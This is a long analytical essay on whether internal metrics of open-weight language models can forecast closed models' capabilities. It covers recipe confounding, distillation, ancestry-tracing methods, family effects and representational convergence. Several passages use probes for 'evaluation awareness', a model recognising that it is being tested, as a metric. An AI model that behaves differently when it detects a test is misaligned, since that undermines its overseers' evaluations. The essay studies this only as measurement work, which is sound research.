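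Open-weight models already differ in their optimisers. According to *MeqMuon* (2026), Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4 were trained with Muon, whereas Llama 3.2, which is common in published pools, was trained with AdamW. A scale that mixes older and newer open models might therefore partly measure the optimiser. The risk is lower for the unembedding matrix than for most others, because developers who use Muon usually still train that matrix with AdamW.

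### Reversals in a contest for predicting accuracy

*Post-mortem on a deep learning contest* (Martin and Mahoney, 2021) found Simpson's paradox in AlphaHat, a metric computed from model weights. AlphaHat had earlier predicted quality trends across hundreds of public pretrained image and text models without access to any training or test data, which is what a forecaster would want from an internal metric.

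AlphaHat combines two properties of each weight matrix. Let λ stand for the squared singular values. Their distribution usually has a long tail of large values, which Martin and Mahoney approximate with a power law, λ^(−α). A small α means a heavier tail, and their theory links this to a better-trained model. The other property is the largest value, λmax. For a network with L layers,

AlphaHat = (1/L) Σ α · log₁₀ λmax

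with the sum over all layers. Lower values are supposed to indicate better models.

The contest supplied about 150 image classifiers, which varied much more in quality than typical public models do. Martin and Mahoney grouped them by number of layers. Within a group, the models differed mainly in batch size, weight decay and dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of the network during training.

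The paradox appeared in a set of 54 models with 7, 10 or 13 layers. Within every group, models with a lower average α were more accurate, as the theory predicts, but when Martin and Mahoney pooled the groups, models with a higher α were more accurate. The average of log λmax tended to rise with accuracy within groups but fell with accuracy in the pool. In the contest's other set, of 96 models, neither trend reversed.

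AlphaHat removed the reversal in the set of 54. Martin and Mahoney argue that its two parts compensate for each other, because α tracks changes in training settings and λmax tracks changes in architecture. That may help explain why AlphaHat worked in that set, but it failed in the other one. It explained no more than 4 per cent of the variation in accuracy in five of that set's six groups. In the sixth it explained 49 per cent, but the relationship ran in the wrong direction. A combination that cancels the confounding in one collection of models may not do so in another.

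Martin and Mahoney write that when a trend reverses within groups, the pooled trend and the within-group trend are often both correct, "depending on what is of interest". A forecaster should use the trend among 10-layer models for a new 10-layer model with different dropout, but the pooled trend is better for a model of unknown depth drawn at random from the same collection. Neither trend is obviously suitable for a closed model whose recipe is not in the collection.

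In *Evaluating natural language processing models with generalization metrics*, Yang, Theisen and colleagues (2022) looked for similar patterns in 360 small translation models that varied in amount of training data, learning rate, width and depth. Several metrics based on the shape of the singular-value distribution tracked translation quality well. But when they added models trained with very large learning rates, the pooled trend reversed because these poorly trained models skewed the fitted line.

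Defenders of such scales can reasonably argue that a pool of competently trained models should show less confounding than these experiments do. Frontier developers tune their settings carefully and would not release a model trained at an absurd learning rate, whereas many of the settings that Kulkarni and colleagues tried were deliberately poor. Yang and colleagues found that the metrics correctly ranked the quality of models trained with the best settings for their amount of data.

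A sample limited to well-trained models would probably still show some confounding. AdamW and Muon are both competent choices of optimizer, and the 16-billion-parameter comparison found different spectra in two models with almost the same MMLU score. The programming results suggest that good recipes can also produce different strengths. Nobody has published a matched comparison at frontier scale, so the amount of confounding among well-trained frontier models is unknown.

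### Fitting each family separately

In the invented example, fitting recipes A and B separately gives the correct slope. The same approach is possible with real model families because the models in a family share much of a recipe. Wu and Wei's forecasts for the next larger model in a family were usually accurate. Forecasters should fit families separately whenever they have enough models.

A model family's training recipe often changes with size. For its scaling experiments, *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* trained models from 399 million to 1.5 billion parameters. As size increased, it raised the training text from 9 to 39 billion tokens and the batch size from 96 to 256 sequences, and lowered the learning rate. This is good practice for getting the best model at each size. But if batch size affects an internal metric, part of the metric's trend with model size comes from batch size,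 and the trend might differ for a developer who increases batch size at a different rate.

The metrics did not always work within families either. Yang and colleagues applied theirs to 51 pretrained language models from Hugging Face and found no particularly strong rank correlation within families. Stable rank, which is related to effective rank, mostly tracked the size of the matrices. In a series of 24 small BERT models, another metric correctly rated wider models as better but wrongly rated shallower models as better too. That error would not have shown up in a family where width and depth increase together.

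For a closed model, the larger problem is that outsiders have no measurements from its family. They can borrow the slope of its line from open families, but not the level. An open model from the same developer is the closest substitute. OpenAI's gpt-oss might share more of GPT-5's recipe than a Qwen model does, but outsiders do not know which parts. If the borrowed slope were right, one internal measurement of the closed model, published with its test scores, would determine the level.

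### Adjusting for recipe variables

Forecasters can also add recipe variables to the regression:

y = a + b·m + c₁·(batch size) + c₂·(weight decay) + …

The coefficient b then describes how capability varies with the metric among models with the same settings. In the invented example, adding an indicator for the recipe changes b from −40 to +50. In the contest, adjusting for depth would serve a similar purpose, and depth is easy to read from a model's weights.

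Most recipe variables are harder to find. *Adam symmetry theorem* (2025) looked up the optimisers of the 28 highest-scoring language models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, but could list only those that developers had disclosed. All of these were variants of Adam, AdamW or Muon, which suggests that recipes differ less in their optimisers than they might. The optimiser can be undisclosed even when a model's weights are public. *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* lists the optimiser of Qwen 2.5 3B, an open-weight model, as "Unknown" in its comparison table.

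Even with full disclosure, a typical pool has too few models to control for every recipe variable. A regression with an intercept, one metric and eight recipe variables has ten coefficients, so it would normally fit ten models perfectly, and that fit would be no evidence that it could predict an eleventh. The forecaster would have to leave out most of the recipe variables and use judgement to decide which ones matter.

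The form of the adjustment also matters. When Kulkarni and colleagues removed the effects of model size and training tokens with a straight-line fit, the correlation between effective rank and loss fell from −0.70 to −0.21. When they instead used the Chinchilla scaling law, a standard nonlinear formula, the correlation was −0.72. An analyst could cite either result as settling whether size and training tokens explain the correlation.

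If the closed model's recipe is secret, a forecaster can estimate every coefficient correctly and still have no recipe values to enter for that model. The forecaster can instead calculate a forecast for each of several plausible recipes. In the invented example, recipes A and B give 80 and 45 at m = 0.8, so the forecast for a model that uses one of them should be "45 or 80". Those values may be too far apart to be useful, but they are better than the pooled line's 31.

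### Suites trained to one recipe

The cleanest design is to train a suite of models, varying one factor in the recipe and holding the rest constant. Kulkarni and colleagues recommend comparing geometric metrics "only across models trained under matched training settings" and using them alongside ordinary performance tests. A forecaster who followed this advice strictly would not apply a scale derived from open models to a closed model whose recipe is unknown.

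Suites are still useful for finding out which metrics are sensitive to the training recipe. If a probe's AUROC had the same relation to a behaviour under AdamW and Muon, with small and large batches, and before and after instruction tuning, that would be evidence that the relation might hold for closed models. Effective rank fails this kind of test in small models, and most probe-based scales haven't been tested this way.

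The saturation claim shows that a single suite is not enough. Careful matching within Pythia made its results precise but not general. Several suites, each with a different recipe and a range of sizes, would let researchers estimate how much the curve shifts between recipes. The forecast for a closed model would then include that shift in its uncertainty.

This takes many recipes. The starting levels of recipes A and B, 40 and 5, have a standard deviation of about 25 points. If ten recipes had the same spread, a 95 per cent prediction interval for an eleventh would be about plus or minus 59 points, too wide to be useful on a 100-point benchmark. If the spread were only 3 points, the interval would be about plus or minus 7 points, and the scale would be useful even to forecasters who didn't know the closed recipe. The calculation assumes that the closed recipe resembles a random draw from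 recipes like those in the suites. Researchers can make this assumption more plausible by building suites that include the kinds of choices frontier developers are likely to make, but only the closed model's developer can check it.

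## Distillation and shared ancestry among open models

Open and closed models probably differ in their use of distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. Distillation could mislead a forecaster by raising an open model's test scores without a matching change in its internal metrics. It also makes models from different developers more alike, so each one adds less information to a fitted scale.

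### Matching outputs

In the classic form of distillation, the student (the model that learns) tries to match the teacher's probabilities for the next token. A model computes these from a score for each token, called a logit. If fᵢ is the logit of token i, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(fᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ/T)

where T, the temperature, controls how evenly the probability is spread. With two tokens whose logits are 4 and 2, the probabilities are 88 and 12 per cent at T = 1, and 73 and 27 per cent at T = 2. A higher temperature gives the student more information about the teacher's less likely choices.

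A company that can reach a closed model only through its interface usually gets text without the full probabilities, but it can still train a student to reproduce that text. Training on text and training on full probabilities both score the student only on its output, so the student need not produce that output the way the teacher does.

### GPT-2 and its student

Haskins and Adams (2025), in *Distilled Circuits*, compared GPT-2, a 2019 model with 12 layers and 124 million parameters, with its student DistilGPT-2, which has 6 layers and 82 million parameters. The task was to continue a series of numbers scattered through a text. Haskins and Adams looked for each model's circuit, the set of components that does the task. They disabled one component at a time by replacing its activations with averages from scrambled prompts, then measured how far the model's preference for the right answer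 over a wrong one fell. The table shows the results for the main attention heads, which carry information between tokens.

| What the head does | Fall in GPT-2 | Fall in DistilGPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Detects the numbers in the series | 33% | 88% |
| Moves them to the end of the text | 42% | 73% |
| Works out the next number | 35% | 78% |
| Detects repeated items | 28% | No matching head |

DistilGPT-2 kept most of the method used by its teacher, GPT-2, but depended much more on each part of it. One of its feed-forward blocks also did the work of two of GPT-2's.

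A linear probe could read individual numbers in the series perfectly from the later layers of both GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2. Yet the margin in favour of the right answer was 6.1 logits in GPT-2 and only 3.8 in DistilGPT-2. A forecaster who used that probe as the metric would have scored the two models the same. A probe for the next number did separate them, with a peak accuracy of 94 per cent in GPT-2 and 78 per cent in DistilGPT-2.

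A student model can keep one of its teacher's abilities and lose another. In *What Survives Distillation?*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) tested GPT-2 and its distilled student, DistilGPT-2, on prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1804 to the year 18", where the model should choose a later year. GPT-2 was right 94.0 per cent of the time and DistilGPT-2 87.3 per cent. An attention head in layer 9 of GPT-2 compares the years, and a head in layer 4 of DistilGPT-2 had a similar attention pattern, with a correlation of 0.945.

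The other task was to complete sentences like "Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a drink to". GPT-2 chose the right name 94.8 per cent of the time, compared with only 35.2 per cent for DistilGPT-2, which is worse than guessing between the two names. DistilGPT-2 had no head for copying the right name to the end. On ordinary stories, however, the two models' activations were similar overall, averaging 0.92 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, so a general measure of internal similarity would not have revealed the lost ability.

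That average compares layers at the same relative depth. The last layers of DistilGPT-2 and GPT-2, matched this way, had a similarity of 0.79, but DistilGPT-2's last layer had a similarity of 0.31 with the GPT-2 layer of the same number. If a scale always takes its metric from layer 5, for example, a difference in depth could look like a difference in capability.

### Larger pairs

Haskins and Adams repeated part of their analysis on Llama 3.1 8B and Minitron-4B. Minitron's developers removed half of Llama's 32 layers and trained the remaining network on 94 billion tokens to match Llama's probabilities. Minitron did slightly better than Llama on the number task, with a margin of 4.9 logits against 4.2. But it was more fragile, as disabling a component reduced its performance by 2.2 per cent on average, compared with 0.8 per cent for Llama. This case comes closest to what would worry a forecaster,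 because the student matches the teacher's score with somewhat different internals. However, the gap in fragility is 1.4 percentage points, much smaller than the 9.2 points between GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2.

To compare whole models, Haskins and Adams pair each teacher component with the most similar student component and calculate

A = average of S × (1 − |I_teacher − I_student|)

where S is the similarity of the two components' activations and I is each component's importance to the task, from 0 to 1. The Llama pair scored 0.98 and the GPT-2 pair 0.95. These scores are less impressive than they look, because GPT-2 scored 0.77 with DistilBERT, a model of a different design that was not its student. GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 also scored 0.94 on a version of the task with number words, which DistilGPT-2 could not do.

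It is hard to generalise from these pairs to current open models. Every student was smaller than its teacher, and neither study included a model of the student's size trained without a teacher, so the students may rely on fewer components because they are smaller rather than because they were distilled. DistilGPT-2 also started with copies of every other GPT-2 layer. A developer that trains on a closed model's text can't copy its layers, so the resulting model probably resembles its teacher less. The studies are good evidence that a student can match its teacher's outputs without reproducing its internals, but weak evidence of how large the mismatch is in a modern model.

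### How much open models learn from closed ones

In February 2026 the American company Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling its Claude models without permission. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), they generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. DeepSeek prompted Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which could then serve as training data. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

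Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from internet addresses, account data and other technical evidence. It competes with them and supports limits on chip exports to China, which gives it an interest in the conclusion. Even if the figures are right, they give only the number of exchanges, without showing how much text went into training or how much it improved the models. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* notes the same gap in later disclosures by US agencies and Anthropic.

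In June 2026 Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory of the largest known distillation campaign against Claude. Chen and Zhang (2026) report in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* that Alibaba had not responded to a request for comment. Qwen models appear in many published pools, but the Qwen 2.5 models in those pools date from 2024, so the accusation is weak evidence about how Alibaba trained them.

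China's Ministry of Commerce called the US government's accusations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The ministry defended the practice but did not explain what any particular company did. Detailed accounts from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax would be better evidence. Some outside researchers also doubt the claims about Kimi K3, citing a lack of evidence and the model's own technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

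Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* argues that distillation contributes less to open models than it used to. Developers mainly use it to generate example answers for supervised fine-tuning, typically for about a million prompts. They then do extensive reinforcement learning, which accounts for a growing share of the final performance. The strongest model is often not the best teacher, so a developer may do just as well with an open one. Lambert also thinks that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 came too early to have benefited much from distilling Claude Fable 5. He bases the argument on knowledge of how developers train models and does not measure the gain from distillation.

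Even if distillation's effect on scores shrinks, its effect on internal metrics may not. Heidari and colleagues found that the direction for evaluation awareness in Olmo 3 changed during supervised fine-tuning and hardly moved afterwards. Many of the example answers used at that stage came from other models, including DeepSeek-R1 for the safety prompts. If other models behave similarly, a small amount of distillation early in post-training could have a lasting effect on a probe.

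Anthropic says that frontier laboratories also routinely distil their own closed models into smaller, cheaper versions. These laboratories have the teacher's weights and probabilities, and often train the student with the same data and tokenizer. A developer that distils a competitor's model normally has only the text it outputs. The closed model in a forecast may therefore also be a student, but of a teacher built in a similar way.

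### A ten-point bonus

Suppose, as an invented example, that a benchmark score y depends on an internal metric m by

y = 20 + 50m

and that learning from a stronger outside model adds 10 points without changing m. If every open model in the pool had such a teacher, the fitted line is y = 30 + 50m. For a closed model with m = 0.9 and no outside teacher, the forecast is 75, but the model scores 65.

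If only half the open models had a teacher, and they had the same average m as the others, the forecast would be 70. The error can be larger than the bonus. Suppose two older models without a teacher have m = 0.2 and 0.4 and score 30 and 40, while two newer ones with a teacher have m = 0.6 and 0.8 and score 60 and 70. The best-fit line is then y = 15 + 70m, and the forecast for the closed model is 78, 13 points too high.

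Adding a variable for distillation to the regression would restore the correct slope of 50, but this requires knowing which models had outside teachers, which the companies and governments dispute. The bonus from distillation may also vary between abilities. Anthropic reports that the campaigns concentrated on coding, tool use and agentic reasoning, so scales for those abilities would be most at risk of distortion.

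The error depends on how the pool differs from the target. If the closed model gained 10 points from its developer's own larger model, again without a change in m, the original forecast of 75 would be right. If distillation raised an open model's m by 0.2 along with its score, the model would stay on the original line and cause no bias. When distillation does cause bias, it makes forecasts too high, whereas developers' tendency to hold back capable models makes them too low. The two errors could partly cancel, but nobody knows the size of either.

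### Tracing ancestry

Developers often build open models from other open models by fine-tuning them, merging several or removing layers, so two models with different names may share most of their weights. Ritch (2026), in *Spanner*, compares two ways to measure such relationships.

PhyloLM compares models' outputs by sampling short continuations of the same prompts from each model and calculating how much they differ. In one test, Ritch used 128 prompts and 32 five-token continuations per prompt. The method also works on closed models, but it cannot show whether two models behave alike because one's weights were copied from the other, because one was trained on the other's text, or because their developers trained them in similar ways.

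Spanner, which is Ritch's own method, uses weights. It describes each layer by how it relates the tokens that all the models have in common, so it can compare models of different sizes and designs. It then measures how far the layers of two models span the same space:

D = arccos(overlap / √(r_A · r_B))

where r_A and r_B are the numbers of independent layers in the two models. If model B is a copy of a 28-layer model A with four layers removed, the overlap is 24 and D = arccos(24/√(28 × 24)) = 0.39. Identical models have a distance of 0, and unrelated ones are close to the maximum of π/2, or 1.571.

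The table gives median distances from a comparison that Ritch designed to find disagreements. The two columns use different scales, so each distance is best compared with the one for unrelated models in the last row of the same column.

| Relationship | Spanner | PhyloLM |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model and its original | 0.141 | 0.249 |
| Model before and after continued pre-training | 1.441 | 0.430 |
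| Distilled student and the base model it started from | 0.478 | 0.523 |
| Distilled student and its teacher | 1.568 | 0.987 |
| That base model and the teacher | 1.568 | 0.796 |
| Pruned model after distillation, and its original | 1.565 | 0.441 |
| Independent models from the same laboratory | 1.568 | 0.779 |
| Independent models from different laboratories | 1.568 | 1.159 |

The methods agree on fine-tuning but not on distillation. By Spanner's measure, a student is as far from its teacher as from any unrelated model, because it inherited none of the teacher's weights. PhyloLM puts students closer to their teachers than models from different laboratories usually are. But the students' base models were even closer to those teachers before distillation. With seven cases and a 95 per cent interval from 0.45 to 1.73 for the students, this is poor evidence that PhyloLM can detect distillation.

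Heavy retraining can prevent Spanner from detecting a model's descent. Llama 3.2 1B began as a pruned copy of Llama 3.1 8B, but after long distillation its distance from the original was 1.565. The same model had the highest probe AUROC in Manek's sample but identified tests at chance. Distillation might have contributed to that mismatch, though one model isn't enough to settle the matter. If it did, it left the model less capable than its metric suggested, which is the opposite of what happened in the invented example.

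Shared training matters to a forecaster even when two models share few weights. Ritch compared two runs of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model that started from the same weights and used nearly identical data. By the end of training, the distance between them was 1.55, so Spanner would classify them as almost unrelated. But because their training was so similar, they would probably deviate from a fitted scale in similar ways. Spanner can find hidden copies in a pool, and PhyloLM can find models that behave alike, but neither directly measures whether two models share errors.

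In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) collected answers to 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models. They measured how well each pair's answers compressed together, after removing the effects of length and character frequency. Pairs whose answers had less structure in common also gave the same wrong answer less often on all ten benchmark families. The partial correlation was modest, averaging −0.22 after adjustment for similarity of meaning and capability. Tieman and Markou also cite earlier findings that models from different providers share wrong answers more often than their error rates predict, so choosing models from different providers does not guarantee that their errors are independent.

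Open models may also influence closed ones. In July 2026 Beijing accused American companies of training on Chinese models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026). If that is true, it might help forecasters slightly, because the open models they study would have more in common with the closed models they make forecasts about.

### What ten related models are worth

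Survey statisticians use the design effect to describe how much information a sample loses when its members come in similar groups. For a simple average over families of sizes nᵢ, it is

design effect = 1 + (Σnᵢ²/Σnᵢ − 1)ρ

where ρ is the correlation between two models of the same family in the quantity being averaged, such as their distance above or below a fitted curve. Dividing the number of models by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

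The ten named models behind the evaluation-awareness law come from four families, with 5, 2, 2 and 1 members. The average family size, weighted by the number of models in each family, is (25 + 4 + 4 + 1)/10 = 3.4. If the correlation between models in the same family is assumed to be ρ = 0.6, the design effect is 1 + (3.4 − 1) × 0.6 = 2.44. The ten models then carry as much information about an average as 4.1 independent ones, and the standard error is 1.56 times what it would be for ten independent models. If ρ were 0.3, the effective sample size would be 5.8.

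Which models a researcher adds matters more than how many. The table keeps ρ at 0.6.

| Pool | Family sizes | Models | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5, 2, 2, 1 | 10 | 4.1 |
| Five more from the largest family | 10, 2, 2, 1 | 15 | 3.2 |
| Five more, each from a new family | 5, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 15 | 7.7 |
| Original, with the two pairs counted as one family | 5, 4, 1 | 10 | 3.4 |

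Adding five more models from the largest family makes the average less reliable, because that family then has two-thirds of the weight. Weighting the families more equally would avoid this loss. The last row applies if two families learned so much from the same teacher that their models are as similar as models from a single family.

These figures do not apply to the slope of a scale. If all the models in a family are 10 points above the curve, their average is 10 points too high, but the differences between them are unaffected. A researcher can therefore learn about the slope by comparing them. For families of equal size n, the design effect for a slope is approximately

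1 + (n − 1) · ρₘ · ρ

where ρₘ is the correlation of the metric within families. Take five families of two models each, with ρ still 0.6. If the two models in each family have the same metric value, ρₘ is 1 and the design effect is 1.6, so the ten models are worth about six. If every family instead has one model at m = 0.4 and another at m = 0.8, ρₘ is −1 and the design effect is 0.4. The ten models are then worth 25 independent ones for estimating the slope.

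This advantage depends on all the families having the same slope. Wu and Wei found that slopes differed considerably between families. When slopes differ, adding models from one family mainly improves the estimate for that family. A forecast for a closed model also depends on the level of the curve, and relatedness among the models reduces the accuracy of that estimate most.

### Family effects

A random-effects model, also called a hierarchical model, includes the similarity within families in the regression:

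y = a + b·m + u + e

Here u is the same for every model in a family, and e is specific to each model. The regression estimates how much u varies between families and treats a new family's u as another draw from the same distribution.

Suppose models scatter around the curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, and ρ is again 0.6. A forecast for a model from an unknown family then has a standard deviation of 10 points, even if the forecaster knows a and b exactly. If the forecaster has measured one other model in the family and found it 10 points above the curve, the best forecast for the new model is 6 points above the curve, with a standard deviation of 8. With four measured relatives, the standard deviation falls to 7. Outsiders have no such measurements for a closed family, so they have to use the widest interval, based on the standard deviation of 10.

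*A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025) fitted a model of this type to 285 open models on 12 benchmarks. It predicted scores from model size and the amount of training text, but a researcher could add an internal metric to the same equations. Each family has its own level on four skills, while size and data have the same effects in all families. Mathematical skill was more strongly associated with training data, and common-sense reasoning with model size.

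Cai and colleagues then predicted the scores of large models such as Llama 3 70B, and nearly all the 95 per cent intervals contained the true score. The fit included smaller models from the same families, so this is good evidence for forecasting within a known family but not for forecasting a new one. They also count a base model and its instruction-tuned version as separate families, which gives 170 families, and assume that families are independent, although Llama 3 and Llama 3 Instruct clearly are not. They defend this by saying that families are a working grouping and not a random sample of all possible families. That is reasonable for describing open models, but applying the estimated spread to closed families then requires a further assumption.

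### Leaving out a family

Leaving out one family at a time and predicting it from the others is a more direct test. A test that leaves out single models is much easier to pass. Suppose three families follow y = 10 + 50m, y = 20 + 50m and y = 30 + 50m, and each has two models, at the same two values of m. A regression with a separate level for each family can predict any single missing model perfectly, because the model's sibling shows the family's level. When a whole family is missing, the regression has to use the average level of the other two. Its predictions are then 15 points too high for the lowest family, 15 too low for the highest, and correct only for the middle one.

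The researcher also has to exclude close relatives that have other names. A test on Llama would be too easy if Minitron or a fine-tuned copy of Llama stayed in the pool. Parent labels on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, are mostly reliable, but Ritch checked 101 stated parents and found two that did not match the model's weights at all. Several other models matched a different model more closely than their stated parent, including one labelled as a pruned base model that came from the post-trained version.

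With four families, the test gives only four results, some of which may depend on one or two models. It also cannot detect an error that all the open families share. In the invented example where every open model gained 10 points from a teacher, the predictions for the left-out families would be perfect, but the forecast for the closed model would still be 10 points too high.

### Related languages

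Linguists face a similar problem, known as Galton's problem, when they look for general laws across languages, because related languages inherit features from a common ancestor. Jäger (2026), in *Computational Typology*, illustrates it with the claim that languages with more speakers have more distinct sounds. When 1,182 languages were treated as independent, the correlation was 0.39. When the model included family effects, the correlation was 0.58 between families but −0.07 within them. Jäger concludes that speaker numbers do not directly affect the number of sounds, and that geography and historical accident probably explain the pattern.

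Another claim survived the same treatment. Languages that use more prefixes also tend to have prepositions, which come before the noun, instead of postpositions, which come after it. Among 422 languages, family effects alone left it unclear whether this held within families. Jäger then added a family tree, which makes Spanish more similar to Portuguese than to Greek. In the tree model, two languages i and j have a covariance of

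(σ²/2λ) · e^(−λt)

where t is the length of the path between them on the tree, σ sets the amount of random change and λ sets how quickly the resemblance fades. The correlation was now 0.73 between families and 0.35 within them, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.07 to 0.62 for the latter.

A scale for language models would be more credible if its metric tracked capability within model families as well as between them. A metric that tracks capability only between families may mainly identify which developers have better training recipes. It could still help forecast a new family whose developer makes similar choices, but it would be a weak basis for forecasting a closed model with an unknown recipe.

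A family tree is harder to transfer from languages to models. Ritch points out that merged models have several parents, so their ancestry does not form a tree. Distillation resembles borrowing between neighbouring languages, which Jäger's models leave out and linguists are only beginning to combine with family trees. Forecasters also have dozens of models, while Jäger had hundreds of languages. A simpler first step would be to check whether pairs of open models that are close by PhyloLM or Spanner also deviate from a fitted scale in the same direction. If they do, the measured distance could replace family labels in the regression.

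## What calibrating a metric removes and what it leaves

Some of the errors in scales built on open models may come from poor metrics. Effective rank changes with batch size, for example, but a better metric might track what a model has learned, however its developer trained it. The strongest reason to expect such a metric comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024), which argues that neural networks represent the world in more similar ways as they become more capable, even if their data, design and training objectives differ. If so, training recipes matter less towards the frontier, and forecasters could apply results from good open models to closed ones with more confidence.

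### The convergence hypothesis

Huh and colleagues expect convergence because few representations can serve many tasks at once, and because larger networks are more likely to find the best one. Their main test compared language models with vision models, using 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image, they found the 10 other images with the closest vectors in the vision model, and the 10 other captions with the closest vectors in the language model. The mutual nearest-neighbour score (mKNN) is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common:

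mKNN = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

where N_A(i) is the list of k neighbours for item i in model A. If the lists share two of their ten neighbours on average, the score is 0.2.

Language models that predicted text better were more similar to the vision model DINOv2. Similarity also rose with results on HellaSwag and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A forecaster could therefore use similarity to a fixed vision model as an internal metric and build a scale on it. However, the highest similarity score was only 0.16, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference. They also note that developers share goals and hardware, which could make their models similar for reasons largely unrelated to the world the models represent.

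### Chance similarity in wide and deep networks

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that two networks can look alike merely because of their shape. The problem is worst for global measures, which compare all the distances or similarities among the inputs at once. The best known is centred kernel alignment (CKA). For each model, it takes the table K of inner products between every pair of inputs, centres it, and calculates

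CKA = ⟨K_A, K_B⟩ / (‖K_A‖ ‖K_B‖)

which is 1 if the two tables match up to scale.

Unrelated networks do not score 0. With n inputs, any dimension of one network has some chance covariance with any dimension of the other, and its expected square is about 1/(n − 1). Networks with d dimensions each have d² such pairs. After the division by the norms, the expected CKA is of order d/n, so wider networks score higher. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the exact average for randomly paired inputs:

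baseline = √(PR_A · PR_B) / (n − 1)

The participation ratio (PR), like effective rank, roughly counts the directions a model's hidden vectors use. Suppose a vision model has a PR of 40, and two language models that have nothing in common with it have PRs of 10 and 160. With 1,024 inputs, the language models' baseline similarities to the vision model are 0.02 and 0.08, so the second looks four times as similar to it as the first.

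The baseline for mKNN is k/(n − 1), because a random list of k neighbours contains each of the other n − 1 items with that probability. With 10 neighbours and 1,024 inputs, the baseline is 0.0098 for a network of any width.

Depth adds a second error. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers and two 48-layer models have 2,304, so the deeper models have more chances of a high score by luck. Gröger and colleagues prove that this excess grows no faster than √(log M), where M is the number of pairs. That limit is about a quarter higher for the 48-layer models than for the 12-layer ones. Larger models tend to be both wider and deeper, so both errors tend to grow with model size.

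### The permutation correction

Gröger and colleagues estimate the chance level for each pair of models by breaking the link between images and captions.

1. Calculate the similarity for every pair of layers and keep the highest value, s.
2. Shuffle the captions so that they no longer match the images, using the same shuffle at every layer. Search all the layer pairs again and keep the highest value. Repeat this many times, for example 200.
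3. Put s and the 200 shuffled values in order, and take the value τ at the 95th percentile.
4. Report (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ.

Suppose a small model scores 0.30 with a τ of 0.20, and a large one scores 0.40 with a τ of 0.34. The calibrated scores are 0.125 and 0.09, so the small model now ranks higher. Each shuffle has to repeat the whole search for the best layer, because correcting every layer pair separately and then choosing the best still favours deep networks.

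Gröger and colleagues retested the hypothesis on 204 pairs of models, drawn from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA language models and five families of vision models. Calibration lowered the correlation between CKA and the language models' capability from 0.86 to 0.45, and they found no systematic rise in calibrated CKA with model size. The correlation for mKNN stayed near 0.85. They conclude that capable models increasingly place the same inputs near each other, but do not converge on the distances between them, and call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

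The same correction would suit the evaluation-awareness metric d, which is also taken from the best layer. A researcher could shuffle the labels "test" and "ordinary" among the prompts and repeat the layer search after each shuffle. But choosing the best layer raises d only slightly in large models, so calibration would barely change the disagreement between Qwen and the other families.

### Whether the global trend disappears

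Shi and colleagues argue that calibration can erase a real trend in CKA. A single layer whose vectors spread over many directions can set τ for the whole model, even if the best match is in another layer. If that layer's baseline grows faster with model size than the best score does, calibration reverses the trend. The table gives the rank correlation between model size and best-layer CKA in four families.

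| Family | Parameters | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56–7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3–13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7–30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| Pythia | 0.07–6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

Calibrated CKA kept the direction of its trend in all four model families when the layer was fixed in advance, at either the middle or the end of the network. But LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA have only three sizes each, too few for a significant trend, so it remains unsettled whether models converge globally.

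The neighbour trend can also depend on such choices. Huh and colleagues clipped extreme activations before comparing models. When Shi and colleagues removed the clipping, the trend in mKNN at the middle layer of BLOOMZ went from 0.84 to −0.92. This result covers one model family at one depth, but a forecaster who relied on this metric would have to justify the clipping.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of requiring neighbours to lie at similar distances as well. The calibrated neighbour score kept 86 per cent of its value with a loose tolerance but 6 per cent with one a hundred times stricter, where its rise with capability also flattened. The paper reports the same pattern in the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs, and treats the trees' growing agreement as evidence of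 global convergence. But in the pairs that Shi and colleagues examined, about 88 per cent of the shared links joined nearest neighbours, so the tree mostly repeats the local result.

### Newer models and cleaner captions

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with more recent language models and found that similarity to vision models levelled off. When they enlarged the collection in which they searched for neighbours from 1,024 items to 15 million, the score between DINOv2 and an OpenLLaMA model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. They take this as evidence that the models share broad categories but not finer structure.

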